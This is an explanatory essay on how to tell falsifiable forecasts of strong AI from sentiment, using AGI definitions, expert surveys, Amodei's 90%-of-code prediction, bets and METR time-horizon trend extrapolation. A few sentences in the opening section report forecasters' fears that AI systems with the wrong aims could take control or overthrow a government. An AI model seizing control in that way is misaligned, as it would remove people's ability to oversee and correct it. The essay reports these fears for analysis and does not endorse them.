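# Expert optimism about near-term strong AI: forecast or sentiment?

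## What it means to say that strong AI is near

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Most specialists think nobody has built it yet. Computer scientists have predicted dates for its arrival since the 1950s. By 2026, company heads, venture investors and podcasters were doing the same, and many of them expected it within ten years.

Some experts forecast strong AI by naming an event, a date and ideally a probability, so that later facts can count against them. Others express a confidence that no particular outcome would contradict, which is better called sentiment. "We are close" could be either, depending on what the speaker would accept as proof that they were wrong.

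### A family of terms

The commonest name for strong AI is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and the two terms are interchangeable here unless a source defines them apart. (The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for something else, the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind.)

AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models under the researchers' direction, describes eight. OpenAI's founding charter describes AGI as systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, but it doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score models against a well-educated adult across ten areas of thinking, such as reasoning and memory,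 instead of setting a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Another term, transformative AI, is defined by its consequences, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Surveys of researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has two definitions. The first is machines that can practise most human professions at least as well as an ordinary person. The second, used in the large surveys run by the researcher Katja Grace and colleagues, requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that practised law, accounting and programming about as well as the average professional might meet the first definition but fall far short of the second. From here on, HLMI has Grace's stricter meaning.

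Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond the best human minds, but people use the word loosely. In his November 2026 essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses it for AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field", which many others would call AGI.

### Soon is different from good

A person can be optimistic about AI by expecting it soon, or by expecting it to turn out well for people. Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano both expect strong AI very early but fear it. In the podcast conversation Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, and that people would probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong aims unless those companies slowed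 down substantially. In the interview Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gave a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

Surveys can measure separately how soon people expect AI to advance and whether they expect its effects to be good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from LEAP, a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, 69.8% of the superforecasters, 57.5% of the experts and 42.0% of a sample of the public expected AI's effect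 on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The groups that were more positive about AI's effects also expected faster progress, which may be why people confuse the two beliefs. But three groups are too few to show that one belief produces the other, and Kokotajlo and Christiano hold one without the other.

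Optimism here means only the expectation that strong AI will come soon. Someone can be enthusiastic about the pace of progress without expecting that. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, for example, expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering that large clusters of AI chips require, but does not expect rapid progress towards general superintelligence (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, 2026).

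### What a date stands for

A careful forecast date summarizes a spread of probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives strong AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2070, and puts the remaining 20% on later or never. The forecaster's median date is 2040, the year by which strong AI is as likely as not to have arrived. The forecaster therefore gives even odds that 2041 will begin without it. Another forecaster with the same median might give a 1% chance, or a 35% chance, of arrival by 2030, and that difference matters far more than the shared median to anyone planning the next few years.

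Surveys add a second median, taken across respondents. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave HLMI, under the definition based on professions, a 50% chance by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. About half of the respondents gave earlier years, and about half gave later ones.

Some dates also come with a condition that people leave out when they quote them. The experts on the LEAP panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, and they put the chance of that at 80%. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts' conditional probability reaches 75% in 2065, so a straight line between the two years puts the unconditional chance at 50% around 2057 or 2058. This estimate is rough, because medians taken across many people do not multiply exactly. Quoting 2050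 without the condition makes the experts sound roughly seven or eight years more optimistic than they are.

### Who makes these statements

AI researchers know how the systems work and which problems have resisted them. Predicting a whole field is a different skill. Somebody can publish for years on one type of algorithm, 80,000 Hours observed in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, without being any good at judging broad trends. (80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation that follows AI closely.)

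The leaders of AI companies see the next generation of models before outsiders do. According to 80,000 Hours, in early 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" in two or three. These leaders also raise money on the prospect that AGI is near. There is a selection effect too, because someone who thought AGI was a century away would be unlikely to have founded a company to build it.

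Venture investors see what customers buy and what founders plan across many young companies at once, which researchers mostly do not. This is good evidence about demand, but it bears much less directly on whether present methods lead to strong AI. Investors also profit when others come to share their expectations. Some are open about their limits or interests. In *2026*, an essay from January 2026, partners at the venture firm Sequoia Capital disclaim any authority to define AGI technically because they are investors. Nathan Benaich, who has written an annual survey of the field for nearly a decade, names several of the AI companies in which he holds investments in *The State of AI Report 2026*, his essay launching the latest edition.

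Commentators such as Patel talk to people in every camp and can compare their arguments, but they depend on evidence from others, and the mood around them changes quickly. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, was finishing the research for a video on why expected dates for strong AI were moving later when new coding agents reversed opinion. In July 2026, he said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the mood about AI had swung wildly since 2021, "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". His own expected dates had moved earlier by about a year.

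Trained forecasters are used to putting numbers on their beliefs and having them scored. They include superforecasters and many regular users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. As of February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, under a four-part definition that includes robotics. Trained forecasters earned their good record on near-term political and economic events, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to something without precedent. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus draws people with an unusual interest in AI. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters and subject experts in one long tournament on existential risks still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

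Many people belong to more than one of these groups. Christiano is a researcher who sits on a company's board, and Benaich is an investor who publishes predictions and grades them a year later. None of them can have a track record of forecasting the arrival of strong AI, since it has never happened before.

### Different dates for different events

Five statements from 2026 illustrate the current range of views. One of the two not yet introduced is an entry in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the list of forecasts that accompanies Benaich's survey. The other is from Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who spoke with Kokotajlo in the November conversation.

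| Who | Date | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Partners at Sequoia Capital, January | Already here | AI with "the ability to figure things out" |
| State of AI Report, October | 2027 | "AGI", without a definition |
| Patel, November | By 2030 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field |
| Erdil, in conversation with Patel, November | 2040 (median) | "Full automation", without further definition in Patel's summary |
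| LEAP panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 (medians, if AGI comes before 2100) | Commercial AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a limited cost |

Judging by the dates alone, informed people seem to differ by about a quarter of a century. Much of that gap comes from the different meanings of AGI in the right-hand column. The Sequoia partners illustrate their claim with an agent, a program that works through a task on its own, that finds a promising job candidate for a start-up founder in 31 minutes. Ten months later, with much stronger models available, Patel still held that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, but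 cannot replace his video editor. The partners and Patel could agree on everything the systems do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they use the term for different things.

Predicted dates also differ because people have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists (probably inside the company that made it), when it is widely used in products and workplaces, and when it measurably affects jobs, productivity or security. American manufacturing saw the productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after factories first adopted it. The gaps between stages may be much shorter for software, given that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

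Patel's 2030 date is for the existence of a system, while "full automation", on a natural reading, requires more than that. The wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, the median date for HLMI was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. 80,000 Hours finds such a wide gap hard to justify, since an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. The respondents may have pictured a world in which people keep a few jobs that machines could do, such as the priesthood, or they may not have thought the questions through. If they didn't think them through, the medians are weaker evidence than the size of the survey suggests.

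Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasters. Erdil and Kokotajlo considered the same event, a burst of self-improvement that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. They disagree about whether AI systems with a fixed stock of chips could keep making AI research more efficient, with each gain enabling the next, for long enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident that they could. His 20% is consistent with a median of 2040 for full automation, since a forecaster can take the possibility of an early date seriously and still think a later one more likely.

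That disagreement at least concerns an event that will or will not happen by a known year. By contrast, the State of AI Report's prediction gives whoever grades it in 2027 only an abbreviation and a year, and the Sequoia partners say their event has already happened. Which statements in the table could turn out false, and how would anyone know?

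## What turns a statement about strong AI into a forecast

A statement about the future can turn out false only if it rules out something that might happen. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a claim has more content the more observations it forbids. "All planets move in circles" has more content than "all planets move in ellipses". A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so a slightly flattened orbit would refute the first claim but not the second. In the same way, "AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030" has more content than the same claim with a 2050 deadline. A claim that fits every possible future has no content, however confidently someone makes it.

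### Five questions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, define a prediction as anything that constrains what we expect of the future. Many remarks about strong AI constrain our expectations a little, and we can judge how much by asking five questions.

1. What is the event? An observer should be able to look and see whether it has happened. "AGI" doesn't qualify until somebody writes down which tasks the system must do, how well and at what cost.
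2. By when? "Soon" never expires. Even "by 2027" leaves a year of doubt, because some people mean the start of 2027 and others the end.
3. How likely? Without a number, a speaker whose date has passed can reply that they only ever thought it probable.
4. Who decides, and on what evidence? The written answer to this is what forecasters call resolution criteria.
5. What would the speaker accept as a miss? If the answer is "nothing", the statement expresses sentiment, whatever dates and figures it contains.

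A forecast stated as a probability can miss without being refuted. Someone who gives strong AI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 also gives a 30% chance that it won't, so they are not refuted if it hasn't arrived by 2036. Popper struggled with this problem, because strictly speaking no single outcome contradicts a probability. In practice, forecasters lose money or points when they miss, and under a sensible scoring rule they lose more the more confident they were.

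Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the State of AI Report's "AGI 2027" fails on the first question. The Sequoia partners' definition fails on it too.

Few speakers answer all five questions, so a fair reader often has to work out what checkable claim they made. Armstrong and Sotala's rule is to look for the most reasonable version that observation could confirm or refute. The reader should not strengthen the claim to make it easier to refute, or weaken it to protect a prediction they favour. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 can be checked as stated. To check the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's date of 2040 for an "Omega point", a reader has to go back to the paper and find out what would count as one.

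Armstrong and Sotala arguably break this rule themselves. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because Gödel's theorem limits formal systems. Armstrong and Sotala replace this with a milder claim, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI and programmers will have to deal with it. They are right that the milder claim is checkable and more likely to be true, but it leaves out the impossibility, which was Lucas's whole point. If programmers run into such trouble, Lucas's original argument should get very little of the credit.

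### Words that hide a number

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent's answer, about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

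Kent wanted a fixed vocabulary in which "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. But a fixed vocabulary is not enough. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por showed volunteers sentences from the panel's reports, and most took the phrase to mean considerably less than that, even when they had the definitions. Budescu and other colleagues later found that readers understood the terms better when the number appeared beside the word. In 2018, Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked about 1,700 people what various phrases meant to them, and the answers for "real possibility" covered much of the probability scale.

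Talk about strong AI is full of such words. jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong who collects AI predictions each year and grades old ones, records Elon Musk saying in 2025 that digital superintelligence "may happen this year" and, failing that, "next year for sure". "May happen" is consistent with any outcome, while "for sure" amounts to a probability near 100% by the end of 2026. Anthropic has written that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, asks what probability "we expect" stands for. It notes that some statements by the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sound like more than 50%, while others read differently.

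"Could" is the vaguest of these words. "AI could do most office work by 2028" is true even if the chance is only 2%, and the speaker can still defend it in 2029 if nothing like it has happened. But a listener may take it as a much stronger claim and plan around it.

### Ninety percent of the code

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* on 10 March 2025, Amodei answered a question about jobs by saying that "what we are finding" is that the world is not far from one "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." In twelve months, he said, AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

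Amodei's statement about "the code" is much better than most statements about AI. It has a quantity and a window that closed on 10 September 2025, so people could check it within the year. But it has no probability, no judge and no definition of "the code". A few minutes earlier, Amodei had put 70 or 80 percent confidence on a larger and vaguer claim, that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive within about two to four years.

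Reporters soon strengthened Amodei's claim. Fortune (2025) wrote of 90% of "all the code produced", and its photo caption said AI would be writing all code by the same time the following year, omitting Amodei's "may". The extraction rule forbids such changes. But "all code" is still a natural reading of the 90 percent claim, and on that reading the claim did not come true.

The evidence on all code is patchy. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, used a program trained to recognise AI-written code on more than 30 million contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, that figure describes the end of 2024, before Amodei made his prediction. The share would have had to triple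 in about nine months to reach 90% by his deadline. After the deadline, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the prediction. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production, and gave the prediction an F. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but its estimate is far below 90%.

*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) used a stricter count, including only changes in which the programmer openly credited an AI tool. Across 5,682 widely used open-source projects, such changes made up 0.48% of the total in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. Many people use AI without declaring it, so these figures are lower bounds and could not by themselves refute Amodei.

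On a more charitable reading, "what we are finding" suggests that Amodei was describing Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written a little over seven months after the prediction, assesses that version. Redwood's best understanding was that AI wrote something like 50% of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into the shared code that colleagues use or the company deploys. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. Counting all code that was at all useful, including small single-use scripts, would bring the company's share closer to 90% than to 50%.

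Despite the miss, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all the company's code, Amodei said "on many teams" and "not uniformly". Redwood Research objected more to this claim of success than to the missed forecast. Later figures suggest that Amodei was right about the direction but expected the change too soon. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That was fourteen months after Amodei forecast 90% within three to six months, and the published figure still doesn't clearly reach 90%.

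Some individuals had AI writing all their code sooner. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, had not written any code for more than two months. The report is true, but it describes one unusually keen user.

By the first anniversary, some observers thought that even the broadest version of Amodei's prediction might have come true. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on a technology blog, guessed that AI was by then writing at least 90% of all new lines of code, largely because people were using it to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers write as much as before and AI adds ten times that amount, AI's share is 10/11, or 91%, even though no programmer has been replaced. But this guess was about the twelfth month, six months after Amodei's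 window had closed.

The remaining possibility is code that matters economically, which is probably what people cared about, since the question was about jobs. jessicata marked the prediction "False in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. A commenter replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of an amount of code, but suggested that Amodei had meant something like economically useful code. Nobody has measured AI's share of that. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, lists reasons why it could be far below AI's share of lines. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job, or much of it may be low-stakes work worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. If AI writes 90 of every 100 lines and each is worth a tenth of a human line, AI's share of the value is 9 parts out of 19, or 47%. If each is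 worth 5% of a human line, the share is 31%, and at 20% it is 64%. This is an extreme case, since not all AI code is low-stakes, but it shows how far AI's share of the value could fall below its share of lines.

Amodei restated the prediction to Patel in early 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said it was about "lines of code" and had come true "at least at some places", but he also called it a very weak criterion. People had heard that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers, which Amodei put at the far end of a spectrum: AI writes 90% of the lines, then all of them, then does 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, then all of today's tasks, and finally demand for engineers falls by 90%.

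Whether the prediction came true depends on how it is read. By September 2025 it had failed for code in general and for merged code across Anthropic. It had succeeded for some of the company's teams, and it may have succeeded if throwaway scripts count, but those two readings deserve less weight because hardly anyone who heard Amodei in March would have had them in mind. He also gave no probability, so we can't tell from his words how bad the miss was. Redwood Research supposes that "three to six months" meant an even chance by about four and a half months, and so perhaps 65% by six. On that supposition, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss about a third of such predictions, but if Amodei had been 95% sure, the miss was a bad one.

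### Two careful definitions of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided much of this trouble by defining AGI in advance in its question to the LEAP panel. It asked about a commercially available system that meets two conditions. First, in every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional who did better than 90% of colleagues in 2025 on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Second, running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. If a translator costs $50 an hour, for example, the system may cost up to $250 for the same work.

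Most of these details close a loophole. Fixing human performance at its 2025 level stops the target from rising as professionals start to use AI. The cost limit excludes a demonstration that works once at enormous expense, and "commercially available" excludes an unreleased model. "Every occupation" is a very strict requirement, because failing at a single one disqualifies the system.

A majority of the panel decides whether such a system exists, so a forecaster is strictly predicting that more than half of the panelists will agree that it does. Some rule of this kind is hard to avoid, because nobody is going to test a machine on 90% of the tasks in every office job, but it means that the panelists' impressions will settle the matter. The voters are also hypothetical, since the institute planned to run the panel until 2028 and the median date for AGI is 2050. Paraphrasing can also change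 the question. A footnote in the institute's own summary describes it as asking when AI outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. That is a higher standard than beating the 90th percentile, which leaves one professional in ten who may still be better than the machine.

Metaculus, the forecasting website, took a different approach with the question that Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, wrote for it. It names particular tests. A copy of the question on a betting site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives the full text. A single system must be able to:

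- pass for human in a two-hour conversation, with images and audio as well as text, against judges who set difficult questions to expose it;
- control suitable robot hardware well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions;
- score at least 75% in every subject of a broad question-and-answer test, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming test called APPS, with one attempt at each.

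The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or report on its progress with the car, so that a developer can't meet the criteria by combining four specialised programs.

These conditions are far easier to check than LEAP's, but less closely related to what most people mean by AGI. 80,000 Hours considers them too strict in one respect, because robotics lags behind and the model car condition could remain unmet long after AI can do remote office work. It also considers them too lax, because none requires the system to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a machine could meet all four and still be useless for most remote jobs.

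The resolution rule also has a weakness. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system, when its developers state confidently and credibly that it meets the conditions, or when a majority of a three-person committee decides that it does, whichever comes first. A company with something to sell could therefore settle the question by announcing that its system qualifies, if Metaculus found the claim credible.

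### A careful question that misfired

In its first survey, in summer 2025, LEAP described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. In the "slow" scenario, it is a capable assistant that rarely produces anything new. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the 23% as the average expert's probability of the rapid scenario.

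A predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and that the rest will choose something slower, should write 23%. So should an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Yet the first expert thinks the rapid scenario has no chance of winning the vote. The predicted share equals the probability of winning only when the panel is sure to be unanimous for or against "rapid".

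In an election forecast, a candidate's expected share of the vote can be very different from their chance of winning, so mistaking one for the other can be a serious error. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) takes a candidate whom polls put at 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points. The candidate is one standard error above the 50% needed to win, which under a normal distribution gives an 84% chance of victory.

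Critics pointed this out in November 2025. One of the survey's authors initially defended the wording, arguing that asking people to predict a group's judgement is an accepted way to handle questions that no plain fact can settle, and that it lets organisers reward accurate answers. By early December the institute had revised its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panelists to pick the rapid scenario.

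Even in the survey's slow scenario, AI could handle about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could make coffee and unload the dishwasher. One critic considered this close to AGI and complained that the survey had no option for less progress. Some participants thought AI had already reached that level. People who disagree this much about current AI can give the same answer about 2030 and mean different things by it.

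### What a bet adds

Two people who bet must answer most of the five questions before the event, because neither will risk money on an outcome the other could later dispute. If someone who cares only about the money willingly risks L to win W, they must also think their chance of winning is higher than L/(L + W), the chance at which they would break even on average.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI claims, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made such a bet at the end of 2024. They listed ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. At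 these stakes, Brundage breaks even on average if the probability that AI can do at least eight is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

In another 2025 prediction that jessicata collected, Brundage expected "very roughly, something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". That wording could express anything from a hunch to near certainty. The bet suggests Brundage was nearly certain about its eight tasks, although the money goes to charity and Brundage may have accepted poor odds for the sake of a public test. The bet reveals little about Marcus's view, because Marcus profits on average as long as the chance of eight successes is below 91%, and so could have accepted it while thinking them quite likely.

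It can make sense to bet on an event you think unlikely if the odds are good enough, though people often quote bets as if the bettor thought the event more likely than not. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, bet that within five years AI would produce papers good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each in running costs. The odds were 3 to 1 in Besiroglu's favour. Risking 1 to win 3 makes sense if the probability of winning is above 25%, so Besiroglu could have made the bet expecting to lose.

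Settling a bet can still require judgement. By the end of 2025, jessicata thought AI could perhaps do the reading task on the Marcus–Brundage list but not any four of the ten. A commenter thought Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 could probably also do the coding task, which asks for more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and noted that 10,000 lines isn't much in some languages. Another pair of bettors used a vague term, "interesting", but agreed on whose opinion would count. Michael Druggan and an opponent each put $1,000 on whether a named mathematician will say, on the last day of 2030, that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research.

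### Does the definition decide the answer?

A sceptic may still object that precision only shifts the argument from the date to the definition, because the definition determines the date. This is partly true, as respondents to Grace's survey gave different dates for HLMI and the full automation of labour.

Forecasters who share a definition can still be decades apart. According to 80,000 Hours, a group of superforecasters in 2022 gave AGI a 25% chance by about 2048, using Metaculus's conditions. A year later Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who follow AI closely, used the same conditions and gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT had come out in between, and the two groups knew very different amounts about AI. Their disagreement is therefore about evidence and how to weigh it, which is the kind of disagreement a good question should bring out.

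If a single definition seems arbitrary, a speaker can give several, with a date and a probability for each. Amodei's spectrum for software engineering would have worked very well for this in March 2025. Because he offered it eleven months later, it explains what he meant but can't be part of the forecast.

A better objection is that vague statements can still carry information. Suppose a company insider would say "we are close" 90% of the time if strong AI were within ten years, and 60% of the time if it were not. A listener who gave strong AI within ten years a 50% chance should then raise that modestly, to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If the insider would say it equally often in either case, perhaps because investors like to hear it, the listener should stay at 50%. The listener can't tell from the statement alone how often the insider would make it in each case.

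A forecast that turns out wrong can also be more informative than a remark too vague to be wrong. When Amodei spoke, AI had recently been writing a few percent of Anthropic's merged code, and seven months later it was writing about half. Listeners who believed the prediction were wrong about September 2025, but those who expected little change were wrong by a similar margin and were further off after that. Redwood Research judged that the prediction had failed but praised Amodei for making it. The group worried that criticizing it in detail would encourage company leaders to make no specific predictions.

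## How forecasters get from evidence to a date

Until the predicted date arrives, readers can judge a forecast of strong AI only by the reasoning behind it. Armstrong and Sotala sort the reasoning behind published AI predictions into six methods: causal models, non-causal models, the outside view, philosophical arguments, expert authority and non-expert authority. Different evidence would refute each method.

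### Six methods and what could refute them

A causal model starts from the causes of progress, such as computing power and researchers' time, and works out what they should produce. Critics can refute it before the predicted date arrives by showing that one of the causes works differently than the model assumes, or that the model leaves out an important one.

A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the best-known example. Such a model fails when new measurements depart from the trend, which may happen with little warning because the forecaster hasn't said what keeps the trend going.

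Forecasters who take the outside view predict from similar cases. Kurzweil saw that transistor counts, disk sizes and network capacity had all grown exponentially, put AI in the same category and concluded that it would grow that way too. This argument fails if AI doesn't belong in that category, and the choice is open to dispute. Someone who groups AI with electricity, which took decades to raise factory productivity, will expect a much later economic effect than someone who groups it with computer chips.

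Philosophical arguments mostly conclude that AI is impossible or that some problem must be solved first. A working system would refute a claim of impossibility. Until one exists, critics can look for a hidden assumption in the argument. Armstrong and Sotala find that Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem assumes a real program would behave like an ideal reasoner who knows everything its axioms imply, rather than like a person, who copes with being inconsistent. Other arguments rule out very little. Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance, but a machine could still beat every human in every situation that humans ever meet.

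When a forecast rests on expert authority, listeners trust the speaker's knowledge because the arguments don't capture all of it. Armstrong and Sotala class company chief executives, historians and physicists as non-expert authorities, and expect them to be no more accurate about AI than anyone else. That was reasonable in 2012, but the heads of today's AI companies see unreleased models and belong closer to the experts. Forecasts based on either kind of authority offer no reasoning to check, so the only evidence against the speaker is a poor record on earlier predictions.

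Many forecasts mix these methods. Kurzweil's forecast of the "Singularity", a period of extremely rapid technological change, grouped biological evolution with computing and used Moore's law in a causal model. Armstrong and Sotala thought the main evidence for the forecast's accuracy was still Kurzweil's own expertise.

### METR's time horizon

Many recent forecasts extend the trend that METR measures in AI models' time horizons. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% success.

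METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time humans took. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the chance is 80%. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. The 80% figure is more useful to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking all of it.

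A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as how long the AI works. AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

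### When could AI do a month's work?

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its length at time t is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

where h₀ is the horizon at the starting date t₀ and d is the doubling time. Solving for the waiting time gives

t − t₀ = d × log₂(h/h₀).

A forecaster might start from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours at 80% success in April 2026 and set a working month of 167 hours as the target. The target is about 54 times the start, or 5.75 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, AI reaches the target in 23 months, in March 2028. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, it takes nearly 32 months, until about the end of 2028.

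The table changes one input at a time, starting from the four-month case.

| Inputs | Months from April 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Start 3.1 hours, doubling every 4 months, target 167 hours | 23 | March 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 21 | January 2028 |
| Doubling every 5.5 months | 32 | December 2028 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 40 | August 2029 |
| Start 1.6 hours | 27 | July 2028 |
| Start 6.7 hours | 19 | November 2027 |
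| Target one working year (2,000 hours) | 37 | May 2029 |

Forecasters can realistically choose different doubling times and starting horizons. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Its current fit for models since 2023, according to Metavert, is 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. The interval for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon METR had published was 1.5 hours, and by 8 May it was 3.1. A forecaster who did the calculation in April would have needed one more doubling than one who did it in May, and would have reached a date about four months later.

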